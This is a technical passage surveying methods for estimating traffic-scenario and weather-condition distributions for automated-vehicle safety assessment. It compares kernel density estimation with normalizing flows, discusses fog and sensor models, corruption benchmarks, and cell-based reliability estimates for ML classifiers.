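Adding parameters makes the motion more realistic but the density harder to estimate. One solution is to assume that some parameters are independent and fit them separately. However, as with night and rain in the two-fleet example, the separate frequencies do not determine how often the conditions occur together. If 10% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 10 metres and 10% involve a vehicle at least 5 m/s slower, independence implies that both happen together in 1% of cut-ins, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Most crashes come from this combination, so the estimated crash probability will be wrong by almost the same factor.

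Conditions such as a slippery road raise the same problem. When de Gelder and colleagues limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², the estimated risk from a braking vehicle ahead rose about fiftyfold. One can include this risk in the total by multiplying it by the share of time that braking is limited, but only if that share is the same in every scenario type. They concede that this assumption is difficult to justify.

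### Letting the data choose

de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, start with far too many parameters and then reduce them. They describe a braking leader by its acceleration at 50 moments plus the duration, initial speed and initial time gap, 53 numbers in all. A singular value decomposition then finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between recorded scenarios. After weighting, each scenario $x_i$ is approximately

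$$x_i \approx \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j v_{ij} u_j ,$$

where $\mu$ is here the average scenario, $u_j$ is the $j$-th pattern, $\sigma_j$ measures its importance and $v_{ij}$ is the amount of it in scenario $i$. The $d$ numbers $v_{i1},\dots,v_{id}$ are the new parameters. Four of them explained 90.4% of the variance for braking leaders. The group fitted a kernel density estimate to these values and sampled new scenarios from it.

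To score realism, they used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. It is the same transport problem as Wiesbrock's bakeries. With $X$ for the scenarios used in fitting, $Z$ for held-out scenarios and $G$ for generated ones, the score is

$$M = W(Z,G) + \beta\,\big[W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\big],$$

and lower is better. The second term penalises a generator that merely copies its training data. With $\beta=0.25$, resampling the recorded braking leaders scored 0.97, and the four-parameter model scored 0.84. In a check on artificial data, where the group could estimate the true distance closely, the score had a correlation of about 0.99 with it.

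The table compares this method with conventional fixed parameters, using kernel density estimation throughout.

| Parameters | Fitted jointly or as independent | Braking leader | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the decomposition | Jointly | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| From the decomposition | Independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Fixed in advance | Jointly | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Fixed in advance | Independent | 2.31 | 1.67 |

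The choice of parameters affected the score much more than the assumption of independence, which made it worse in only one of the four comparisons. This is limited evidence that the assumption is safe. A joint density fitted to only 231 cut-ins is so blurred that ignoring the dependence makes little difference to the score. The score also averages over all scenarios, so an error in the one scenario in a thousand that leads to a crash barely changes it.

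The new parameters have no physical meaning, which makes it hard for a tester to request only scenarios that start at, say, 15 m/s. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (de Gelder, Cator and colleagues, 2021) expresses such a requirement as a linear equation in the new parameters. The sampler picks recorded scenarios with a probability that depends on how nearly they satisfy the equation, then adds noise only in directions that keep the equation true. The paper demonstrates the method on 99,840 five-second speed profiles from American motorways.

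### A fortyfold disagreement

Normalizing flows are another way to fit the density. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) tests whether the choice of method affects the estimated risk. It uses 2,916 cut-ins extracted from highD, each described by four parameters: the initial speed of the car under test, the speed of the other vehicle, its sideways speed, and the initial distance between the two. The system under test was a driver model that brakes gently at the first sign of danger and harder if the danger grows.

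They fitted both kinds of density to increasing shares of the data, from 10% (292 cut-ins) to all of it, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The flow had four invertible layers, and each time they trained it from four random starting points and kept the best result. For the kernel estimate, they used Gaussian kernels and leave-one-out cross-validation.

On held-out cut-ins, the flow gave a higher average log-likelihood than KDE at every data size except the smallest. With more than 30% of the data, the middle half of the flow's results lay entirely above the middle half of KDE's. De Gelder and colleagues then looked only at extreme cut-ins, those for which no other held-out cut-in was higher on all four parameters, or none was lower on all four. KDE did significantly better on these with up to 40% of the data, and the two models were about equal with more.

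They next estimated the crash probability with 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 importance-sampled simulations. On average, the estimate was roughly 40 times higher with KDE than with the flow.

A likely reason is that KDE places a bump of the same width on every recorded cut-in, including the outermost ones. This puts some probability on gaps shorter, and speed differences larger, than any in the recordings, and the driver model crashes in those cases. The estimates also fell as the amount of data grew, which fits this explanation because more data makes the bumps narrower. De Gelder and colleagues think KDE may overestimate the tails, but that flows may also put too little probability there. They don't say which estimate is better, because no ground truth is available.

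The held-out data can't show whether a model estimates the density of the dangerous region correctly. Suppose that region contains one cut-in in 10,000, and a model assigns it a density 40 times too low. The average log-likelihood then falls by only about $10^{-4}\times\ln 40$, or 0.0004, which is too small to detect. A sample of 2,916 cut-ins would probably contain no example from that region. The comparison at the extremes is more relevant, but it includes harmless extremes, such as a vehicle that pulls in very far ahead.

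Observing real crashes wouldn't easily settle which estimate is right either. The recordings contain no collisions or near-collisions, and their drivers were people, not the simulated driver model. If the two estimates were 40 crashes per million cut-ins and one per million, ruling out the higher one with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 crash-free cut-ins with the system in control. Researchers could instead generate artificial cut-ins from a known density and see which method recovers its tail, but how well the result carried over would depend on whether real traffic has a tail of that shape.

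The spread between repetitions does not show how accurate an estimate is. With all the data, KDE's 50 results were almost identical because it produces the same density each time from the same cut-ins.

### When are there enough data?

An earlier paper, by de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, proposed a test for whether a field study has collected enough. It asks how far the estimated density $\hat f$ is likely to be from the true density $f$, as measured by the expected value of $\int (f-\hat f)^2dx$. Since $f$ is unknown, they substitute $\hat f$ into a standard approximation, which for a Gaussian kernel is

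$$J(n) = \frac{h^4}{4}\int \big(\nabla^2 \hat f(x)\big)^2 dx + \frac{1}{(2\sqrt{\pi})^{d}\, n h^d},$$

where $n$ is now the number of recorded events, $h$ is the bandwidth and $d$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the error from smoothing away detail, and the second is the error from having a finite sample. On artificial data with a known density, $J$ followed the true error closely and was always somewhat above it.

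They then applied the test to about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving, each described by its average deceleration, reduction in speed and final speed. When they assumed that deceleration was independent of the other two parameters, about 800 manoeuvres were enough to reach a target of $J=0.003$. Without that assumption, they extrapolated that they would need about 28,000, or some 600 hours of similar driving. $J$ can't be used to check the assumption, because assuming independence lowers $J$ whether or not the parameters are independent.

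From experience, de Gelder and colleagues suggest a target error of around 0.001 for analysing edge cases as well as ordinary driving. Their fitted curve for dependent parameters, $0.019\,n^{-0.18}$, where $n$ is the number of manoeuvres, reaches that target only at about 13 million manoeuvres, or 270,000 hours of driving. They fitted the curve to fewer than 3,000 manoeuvres, so this extrapolation is a rough indication at best. Squared error is also a poor measure of risk, because it gives most weight to regions where the density is high.

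The 2023 paper by de Gelder and Op den Camp addresses this by asking how uncertain the risk itself is. They redrew the recorded scenarios at random with replacement, refitted the density and recalculated the crash probability, 1,000 times over. The spread of the results gives $\sigma_{\text{data}}$, the uncertainty due to limited recordings, while $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ is the uncertainty due to limited simulations. With $\sigma_\mu^2=\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\sigma_{\text{sim}}^2$ and $\sigma_E$ for the standard error of the exposure $E$, the variance of the risk is

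$$E^2\sigma_\mu^2 + \mu^2\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_E^2\sigma_\mu^2 .$$

The results below are for the 63 hours of recordings and a simplified cruise control, with no driver to intervene.

| Scenario | Exposure per hour | Crash probability $\mu$ | $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ | $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking leader | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
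| Cut-in | 4.71 ± 0.52 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.62 ± 0.34 | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

The limited recordings contributed at least ten times as much uncertainty as the limited simulations, so running more simulations would have reduced the total uncertainty very little. A single event could also change the estimated risk. After about 37 hours, the car, travelling at 27.9 m/s, approached a vehicle travelling at only 11.5 m/s, and the estimate for that scenario type rose visibly.

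These intervals assume that kernel density estimation is appropriate. For cut-ins, the standard deviation already seems large at 75% of the estimate, but changing the density model in the highD study changed the result by a factor of 40. A realistic interval would have to include the uncertainty from that choice. The exposure estimate is much more reliable. It is a count with a standard error, and it could support a numerical claim for the same route in similar conditions, which the crash probability could not yet do.

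The difficulty already appears at fairly modest levels of rarity. Regulation 157 requires that a lane-keeping system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose treating a scenario as foreseeable unless its parameters lie in a range with less than a 1% chance of occurring in an hour. For cut-ins, the limit came out at a gap of 0.81 metres. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, that is about one cut-in in 470, and the 63 hours contained only 297. The width of the kernel therefore had a large part in setting the limit. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that large-scale deployment may call for a much lower threshold, and that this would take more data. (Events that no one has recorded need methods of their own.)

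### Traffic is not images

For a cruise control that works with distances and speeds, the scenario parameters contain most of what the system receives. A network that reads camera frames or lidar clouds receives something quite different. A vehicle cutting in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s may be a white lorry against low sun or a grey car in spray, and both have the same parameters. Writing $s$ for the sequence of sensor inputs during a scenario of type $C$,

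$$p(s\mid C) = \int p(s\mid x, C)\, f_C(x)\,dx .$$

The methods above estimate $f_C(x)$, the density of the traffic parameters. They do not estimate $p(s\mid x,C)$, the distribution of what the sensors record in such traffic, even though the sensor data contain nearly all of the dimensions. The highD recordings could not supply this distribution because the drone filmed from above. TNO's car carried a camera, but the calculation used only the positions and speeds that the software derived from the camera and radar.

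The simulations also assume that perception works. In the 2024 study of parameters, the car under test sees every vehicle within 100 metres. The 2023 simulations are deterministic, and de Gelder and Op den Camp leave random sensor errors outside their scope. With a real detector, $x$ alone no longer determines whether a scenario ends in a crash. If the network recognises the other vehicle half a second late while the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the gap is 5 metres shorter when the car starts to react. One would have to replace $R(x)$ with a crash probability averaged over all the images that can accompany $x$.

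That average may also depend on conditions that change the traffic. For example, drivers may leave longer gaps in heavy rain, when the camera's view is also poorest. TNO made its recordings in daytime and good weather, so they cannot be used to estimate how gaps and visibility vary together.

Exposures can still serve as weights in an operational profile whose conditions are scenario types. To measure a detector's miss rate in cut-ins, an assessor would then need sensor recordings of cut-ins representative of those the fleet encounters. At TNO's rate of 4.71 cut-ins per hour, recording 1,000 separate ones would take about 210 hours of driving.

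## How do weather, lighting and sensor degradation enter the distribution?

What the sensors record in a given traffic situation depends largely on the weather, the light and the state of the lens. Let $w$ stand for these conditions, including the rain rate, the visibility, the sun's position and any dirt on the lens. The distribution of the sensor input $s$ is then

$$p(s)=\int p(s\mid w)\,\pi(w)\,dw .$$

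Here $\pi(w)$ describes how often each condition occurs where the system operates, and $p(s\mid w)$ describes what the sensor records under that condition. Weather station records and trip logs help to estimate $\pi(w)$, but they contain no images, so estimating $p(s\mid w)$ requires another source, such as a fog simulator. The simulator's images can't be used to estimate how often a fleet drives in fog.

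### Joining trips to weather records

The simplest way to estimate $\pi(w)$ is to match a log of trips or frames to weather records by time and place. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026), which uses marina cameras, assigns each frame the nearest hourly weather observation if one exists within an hour. It also labels each frame as day, night or transition based on the times of sunrise and sunset, with a 30-minute buffer on either side. The sun's position can be calculated exactly from time and place, and the *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) lists the sun's elevation for each of 100,000 frames. The matched weather is less certain, because a shower can pass between two hourly records and fog can fill a valley while the nearest station stays clear.

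Itkonen and colleagues made such an estimate for nearly all of Finland, on behalf of a tyre manufacturer. In *Distribution of Road Conditions and Road Temperatures in Finland as Kilometres Driven* (Itkonen, Mesimäki and Innamaa, 2022), they took three years of surface readings from 276 stretches of main road and weighted each stretch by its traffic. For a given region and day, the share of driving in road condition $c$ is

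$$\frac{\sum_i T_i L_i\, q_{ic}}{\sum_i T_i L_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of vehicles on stretch $i$, $L_i$ is its length and $q_{ic}$ is the fraction of the time it was in condition $c$. They calculated day and night separately, since both traffic and road conditions differ between them. Over an average year, 56% of kilometres were on dry roads, 29% on wet or moist ones and 12% on snow, ice, sleet or frost. The shares change a great deal from month to month.

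| Share of kilometres | Dry | Wet or moist | Snow, ice, sleet or frost | Salted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 17.7% | 28.0% | 45.0% | 9.3% |
| July | 84.7% | 15.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| November | 21.1% | 51.6% | 18.8% | 8.4% |

Itkonen and colleagues had no surface readings for regional roads and city streets, which carry 52% of the traffic, so they estimated conditions there by adjusting the main-road figures after consulting maintenance experts. For regional roads, for example, they counted a main-road reading of dry and below freezing as snowy. The readings also describe the road surface rather than visibility, which matters more to a camera.

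Vehicles can supply better traffic data. *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) combines data from road weather stations with position and speed records, taken every one to five seconds, from roughly 5–10% of the vehicles around Buffalo and Niagara. The data cover only 73 days in autumn, December and March, so they can't provide annual frequencies.

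### Hours, kilometres and frames

The share of driving in rain also depends on what one counts. Suppose it rains for 8 hours out of 100. A taxi company has 100 cars on the road in dry weather and 130 in rain, when demand is higher. The cars average 30 km/h and pass 40 pedestrians an hour in dry weather, compared with 24 km/h and 20 pedestrians an hour in rain.

| Unit | Dry | Rain | Share in rain |
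|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the calendar | 92 | 8 | 8.0% |
| Hours driven | 9,200 | 1,040 | 10.2% |
| Kilometres driven | 276,000 | 24,960 | 8.3% |
| Pedestrians passed | 368,000 | 20,800 | 5.3% |

If a camera records at a fixed rate, the share of frames taken in a given weather or lighting condition equals the share of hours driven in that condition. If it saves a frame every ten metres, the share of frames equals the share of kilometres instead. A claim about errors per frame and a claim about missed pedestrians therefore need different weights for each condition, even for the same fleet and month.

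The drop in speed is real, though its size here is invented. Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh (2016) found that vehicles slow down in rain and snow, more so on unlit roads, but found no difference in speed between daylight and darkness. *Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types* (2019) allows for such effects on 43 Finnish main roads. It estimates the conditions around a vehicle picked at random from traffic, accounting for the time vehicles spend on each stretch.

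Crash statistics are a poor substitute for these measurements because they also depend on how dangerous each condition is. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, about 21% of American crashes happen in bad weather or on slippery roads, and about 5% of those involve fog. That means about 1% of all crashes involve fog, but the share of driving that takes place in fog may be different.

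### Labelling the recordings

A developer can also label the conditions in the recordings themselves. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) lists the labels for the 69,863 training images in BDD100K. The table compares them with the driving dataset in *Where, What, Why* (2025).

| Weather | BDD100K | *Where, What, Why* |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or sunny | 53.5% | 66.7% |
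| Overcast | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Rain | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Snow | 7.9% | 0.36% |
| Fog | 0.19% | 0.11% |

The share of snow differs by a factor of 22 across the datasets. Each dataset's share depends on where people drove and which clips they kept. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, describes roughly equal numbers of day and night videos, a balance few fleets would see. The Zenseact team chose its frames for diversity. To get operating frequencies, a fleet operator would have to label a random sample of everything its cars recorded.

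Labelling by hand is reliable but slow. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three people labelled each of 503,875 images, and the labels included whether there was spray on the road or water on the windscreen. Automatic labelling used to be poor. For example, the classifier in the BDD100K paper was only 50–60% accurate on weather and scene type.

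Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, need no special training for the task. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested three of them on 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset from northern Europe. The best at recognising fog, Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled the weather correctly in these shares of frames:

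| Condition | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. It had apparently confused lying snow with falling snow, which a clearer definition might fix. Light fog at night is a more serious difficulty. If a model recognises a fraction $r$ of foggy frames and wrongly reports fog in a fraction $f$ of the others, then a true fog share of $q$ produces an observed share $o = rq + f(1-q)$, so

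$$q=\frac{o-f}{r-f}.$$

With $r$ at 9% and $f$ close to zero, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ changes $q$ by more than one percentage point, which is several times the share of fog in either dataset above.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), the best model identified the condition shown in 73% of 2,320 images, which covered 232 road, weather and scenery conditions. Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for use on board but good enough for offline auditing under human supervision. Most of the images show daytime scenes, and the test did not measure false alarms, which must also be known to estimate how often each condition occurs. Current models may do better, but an operator would still have to check them on hand-labelled frames from its own fleet.

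### What fog does to a camera and a lidar

The standard model of fog in an image goes back to Koschmieder's law. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, write it as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, $I$ is its brightness in fog, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself and $d$ is the distance to the object. The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ measures the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, or about $3/\beta$.

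For example, fog with $\beta = 0.03$ per metre and brightness 0.8 gives a visibility of 100 metres. A person in a dark coat of brightness 0.2 stands 50 metres away against a wall of brightness 0.6. The transmission $t$ is $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, so the coat appears at 0.67 and the wall at 0.76. The difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.09. The fog adds the same brightness to both, so the fraction of contrast that remains is exactly $t$, or 22%. At 100 metres it would be 5%.

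The label "fog" is too coarse. If half of a fleet's foggy frames have a visibility of 50 metres and half have 300, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast at the lower visibility and 61% at the higher, or 33% on average. A simulator set to the mean visibility of 175 metres would give 42% in every frame and would never produce a nearly invisible pedestrian at that distance. Estimating $p(s)$ requires the distribution of visibility, preferably measured at the vehicle.

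Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the returning signal falls as $e^{-2\beta d}$. In the same fog, an object 50 metres away returns only 5% of the power it would return in clear air. The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor. For each point, the simulator that Mohamed and Huang use calculates the returns from the object and the fog and keeps the stronger. If the fog's return is stronger, the simulator moves the point closer to the sensor, which creates a false obstacle.

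### Rain, snow, darkness and faulty sensors

Snowflakes and raindrops are large enough to affect individual laser beams, so an average attenuation misses part of the effect. *WILD SAM* (2026) lists several physical models. One calculates how snow particles block each beam, and another models rain, snow and fog by combining random sampling with the theory of how droplets scatter light. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in real recordings, snowflakes add considerable noise to the lidar points but affect radar less.

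In low light, much of the noise comes from the small number of photons. A pixel's photon count varies randomly by about its square root, which is 1% of the count at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Brightening a dark image also amplifies this noise. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. With the same threshold, it missed 28–36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within 20%, but resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

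Becker and colleagues found that darkness shifted the response curves of a smaller vehicle-detection network much more than daytime weather did. Compared with clear days, night shifted the curves by 1.8 to 2.4 units, whereas overcast skies, rain and snow by day shifted them by 0.4 to 0.5, about as much as the curves varied between two samples of the same condition. For such a detector, an error in the share of night driving would probably affect the estimated failure rate more than an error in the share of daytime rain.

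Glare depends on where the car is heading. For a level camera, the angle $\theta$ between the sun and the direction of view satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \cos e\,\cos a,$$

where $e$ is the sun's elevation and $a$ is the horizontal angle between the sun and the car's heading. A sun 10° above the horizon and 15° to one side is about 18° from the centre of the image. An operator can calculate from its logs how often its cars drive towards a low sun, but needs weather records or images to know whether clouds or buildings hid it.

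Dirt on a lens covers the same pixels until someone cleans the lens or rain washes it off. An hour of video through one muddy lens contains thousands of frames but only one example of mud. Sensors and lenses also age, so $\pi(w)$ changes as a fleet gets older, and tests on new cars include no examples of wear. Miscalibration misaligns camera and lidar data. An error of half a degree shifts an object 50 metres away by 44 centimetres. Wang and colleagues recorded temporary misalignments when their car drove over bumps and uneven roads, and blurred images when mist or dust covered the lens. Published frequencies for such faults seem to be scarce, though fleet operators could estimate some from cleaning and repair records.

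### Corruption benchmarks have no frequencies

Researchers often test networks on artificially damaged images. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five severities. Its summary score gives every severity the same weight. Equal weights are convenient for comparing networks but arbitrary as an operational profile. In the hypothetical example below, the network's error rate at each fog severity stays the same, and only the mix of severities changes.

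| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% | |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Inland fleet | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 3.2% |
| Coastal fleet | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 14.9% |

The severities are also settings in a program, so even an operator with a complete record of visibility would first have to work out which visibility corresponds to severity 3. Foggy Cityscapes does use physical units. It renders every image at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, so each visibility accounts for exactly a third of the foggy images (*Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions*, 2024). *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset, has 333 day scenes and 333 night scenes. *DRIVE-C* (2026) adds optical and sensor faults, with severity labels,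 but starts from ten clips of about four seconds each, all recorded in Michigan on two days in April.

Balanced sets of real images have the same limitation. *IUPUI Driving Videos and Images in All Weather and Illumination Conditions* (2021) aims for equal numbers of videos in each category. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) uses 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather from the BDD100K validation set. In the full set, those conditions occur in the ratio 78 to 11 to 11, so equal weighting roughly triples the shares of rain and snow.

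The choice of weights can also change which method appears better. Becker and colleagues predicted a detector's error curves from its internal features and, for comparison, from image brightness alone. For vehicles, the internal features did clearly better when six combinations of road type and time of day had equal weight. When the weights were proportional to each combination's number of test images, neither method was clearly better, because brightness did better in city scenes, which made up 62% of the images.

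### How far simulated conditions are from real ones

Mohamed and Huang measured the gap between simulated and real fog directly, though imperfectly. They added fog to 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public dataset and trained detectors on the result. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The detector trained on simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres scored 0.319 on such fog, but 0.063 on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog. A detector trained only on clear Waymo images scored 0.065 on the same real images, so training on simulated fog did not help. When they repeated the test with Multifog KITTI, an older simulated dataset, the fog-trained and clear-trained detectors both scored 0.060.

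Unrealistic fog does not explain the whole drop from 0.319 to 0.063, because the real images also come from different cameras and another part of the world. A detector trained on real foggy images from the same collection scored 0.255 on a held-out part of it, so unfamiliar cameras and roads may explain much of the drop. Testing the Waymo detectors on the clear frames in Seeing Through Fog would help to separate the two effects.

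Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people is not necessarily more useful for training a network. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than Multifog KITTI's 93% of the time. But when Mohamed and Huang trained first on simulated fog and then on real fog, with the learning rate raised tenfold, Multifog KITTI gave the higher score, 0.267 against at best 0.261 for their own fog. At the default learning rate, training first on any of the simulated sets gave a worse result than training on real fog alone.

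Becker and colleagues' results suggest that tests on artificial degradations can overstate the benefit of adapting a detector to its conditions. Adjusting a person detector's threshold to the predicted conditions raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.020 on 17 artificial degradations but by only 0.006 on real BDD100K images. The comparison is rough, because the images came from different datasets and the real conditions were combinations of road type and time of day.

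Simulators also omit some real conditions. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary snow simulations lack ice and water on the sensors and parked cars covered in snow. Mohamed and Huang's simulator models daytime fog, but 67 of the 130 foggy training images in BDD100K were taken at night, when headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. For a numerical reliability claim, simulated conditions are therefore useful mainly for finding failures. The failure rate in fog has to be measured on data recorded in real fog, and Taylor and colleagues note that real test sets for bad weather are still small.

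### Rain, darkness and dirty lenses together

Weather and lighting labels can contain a strong dependence that doesn't exist in the actual conditions. In BDD100K, 12.6% of the training images are labeled overcast and 40% are labeled night. If these labels were independent, about 3,500 images would have both, but only 72 do. Annotators probably couldn't see the clouds in the dark and chose "clear" instead. Rain is easier to see at night, and 2,208 images are labeled both rainy and night, close to the 2,030 or so expected under independence. An ontology-based weather model fitted to these labels would reproduce the dependence between overcast and night.

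Rain makes a dirty lens more likely because wet roads throw up spray. Suppose a fleet spends 10% of its time in rain and 30% in darkness, and has a dirty lens 5% of the time. Multiplying these shares gives 0.15% for all three together. But if it rains during 12% of the dark hours, and the lens is dirty 30% of the time when it rains in the dark, the true share is $0.30\times0.12\times0.30$, or 1.08%, about seven times as much. Suppose also that pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, and that the detector misses 20% of them in that combination and 0.1% otherwise. The true overall miss rate is then 0.31%, but the estimate based on multiplying the shares is 0.13%.

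An operator can avoid most of this error by counting combinations of conditions directly, if the logs record rain, light and the state of the lens together. The sensor model must also cover combinations, because a drop of water on the lens does little harm at noon but can spread a headlight's glare across much of the image at night.

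## Can the input space be divided into cells weighted by use?

Dividing a condition such as "rain at night" more finely requires someone to name another attribute. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the input space itself into very small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often its inputs arrive in use and how often the network misclassifies them. They multiply the two estimates and add up the results for all cells. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the method and tried it on robots.

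### Cells smaller than the gap between classes

Let $w_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The pmi is then

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\lambda_i ,$$

the same sum as for operating conditions. To measure $\lambda_i$, an assessor has to know the right label for the inputs in the cell, so the cell must be small enough for all of them to share one.

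The cell size comes from the class separation distance, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured in four image datasets (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). They scaled pixel values to the range 0–1 and defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. Data are $r$-separated if examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the two closest training images of different digits were 0.737 apart, so $r$ is about 0.369. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the distance was 0.212, so $r$ is 0.106.

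If the sides of a cell are shorter than $r$, every point in it lies within $r$ of any labelled example it contains. No point can lie within $r$ of examples from two classes, so the whole cell can take the example's label.

For the weights, Zhao and colleagues fit a kernel density estimate and multiply its value at the centre of each cell by the cell's volume. They find the variance of each weight by redrawing the data with replacement and refitting. For the error rates, they draw $n$ random points in each cell and count the mistakes, which gives a variance of $\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)/(n-1)$. If all these estimates are independent,

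$$\hat\lambda=\sum_i \hat w_i\hat\lambda_i ,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\sum_i\Big[\hat\lambda_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)+\hat w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda_i)\Big],$$

and an upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ is $\hat\lambda+z_\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)}$. For 97.5% confidence, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96.

### The two-dimensional example

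Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a problem posed by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square with one of two labels, which one can think of as red and green traffic lights. They estimated $r$ at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells. They also tried the method on two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Unweighted cell average | Weighted estimate |
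|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens example, the boundary between the two labels runs near the middle of the square. Most of the errors and most of the inputs are there. The unweighted average gives a corner with few or no inputs as much influence as the middle, so it is lower than the weighted estimate. In the sparse dataset, the points are spread fairly evenly, and the two estimates are nearly equal.

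The gap between the cell average of 0.0049 and the test error of 0.0180 is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that the test points are random draws from use. If so, both figures estimate the same pmi, yet the test error is about 3.7 times the cell average. They attribute the low cell average to the network's robustness, meaning that its answers rarely change under small disturbances.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the cells are labelled. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) uses what appears to be the same dataset, with the same $r$, and gives its size as 4,674 points, so at least 92% of the 62,500 cells must be empty. Zhao and colleagues label each empty cell with the network's majority answer on random points in the cell. If the network is wrong everywhere in such a cell, the cell's estimated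 error rate is zero, and with two labels the estimate cannot exceed one half. The procedure assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, so it misses regions where the network is consistently wrong. The other datasets fit this explanation, since the gap was nearly tenfold for the sparse data and only 1.5-fold for the dense data.

The published 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens example is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. This matches the formula only if the 0.000004 listed as the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. The test error is well above both bounds.

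### From a square to an image

MNIST images have 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing the range of each pixel into four intervals gives cells with sides of 0.25, comfortably below $r$, and

$$4^{784}\approx 10^{472}$$

cells. Three intervals per pixel would also satisfy the separation rule, and would still give about $10^{374}$. MNIST has 70,000 images, so practically every cell is empty. (CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image and cells of side 0.1, would need $10^{3072}$.)

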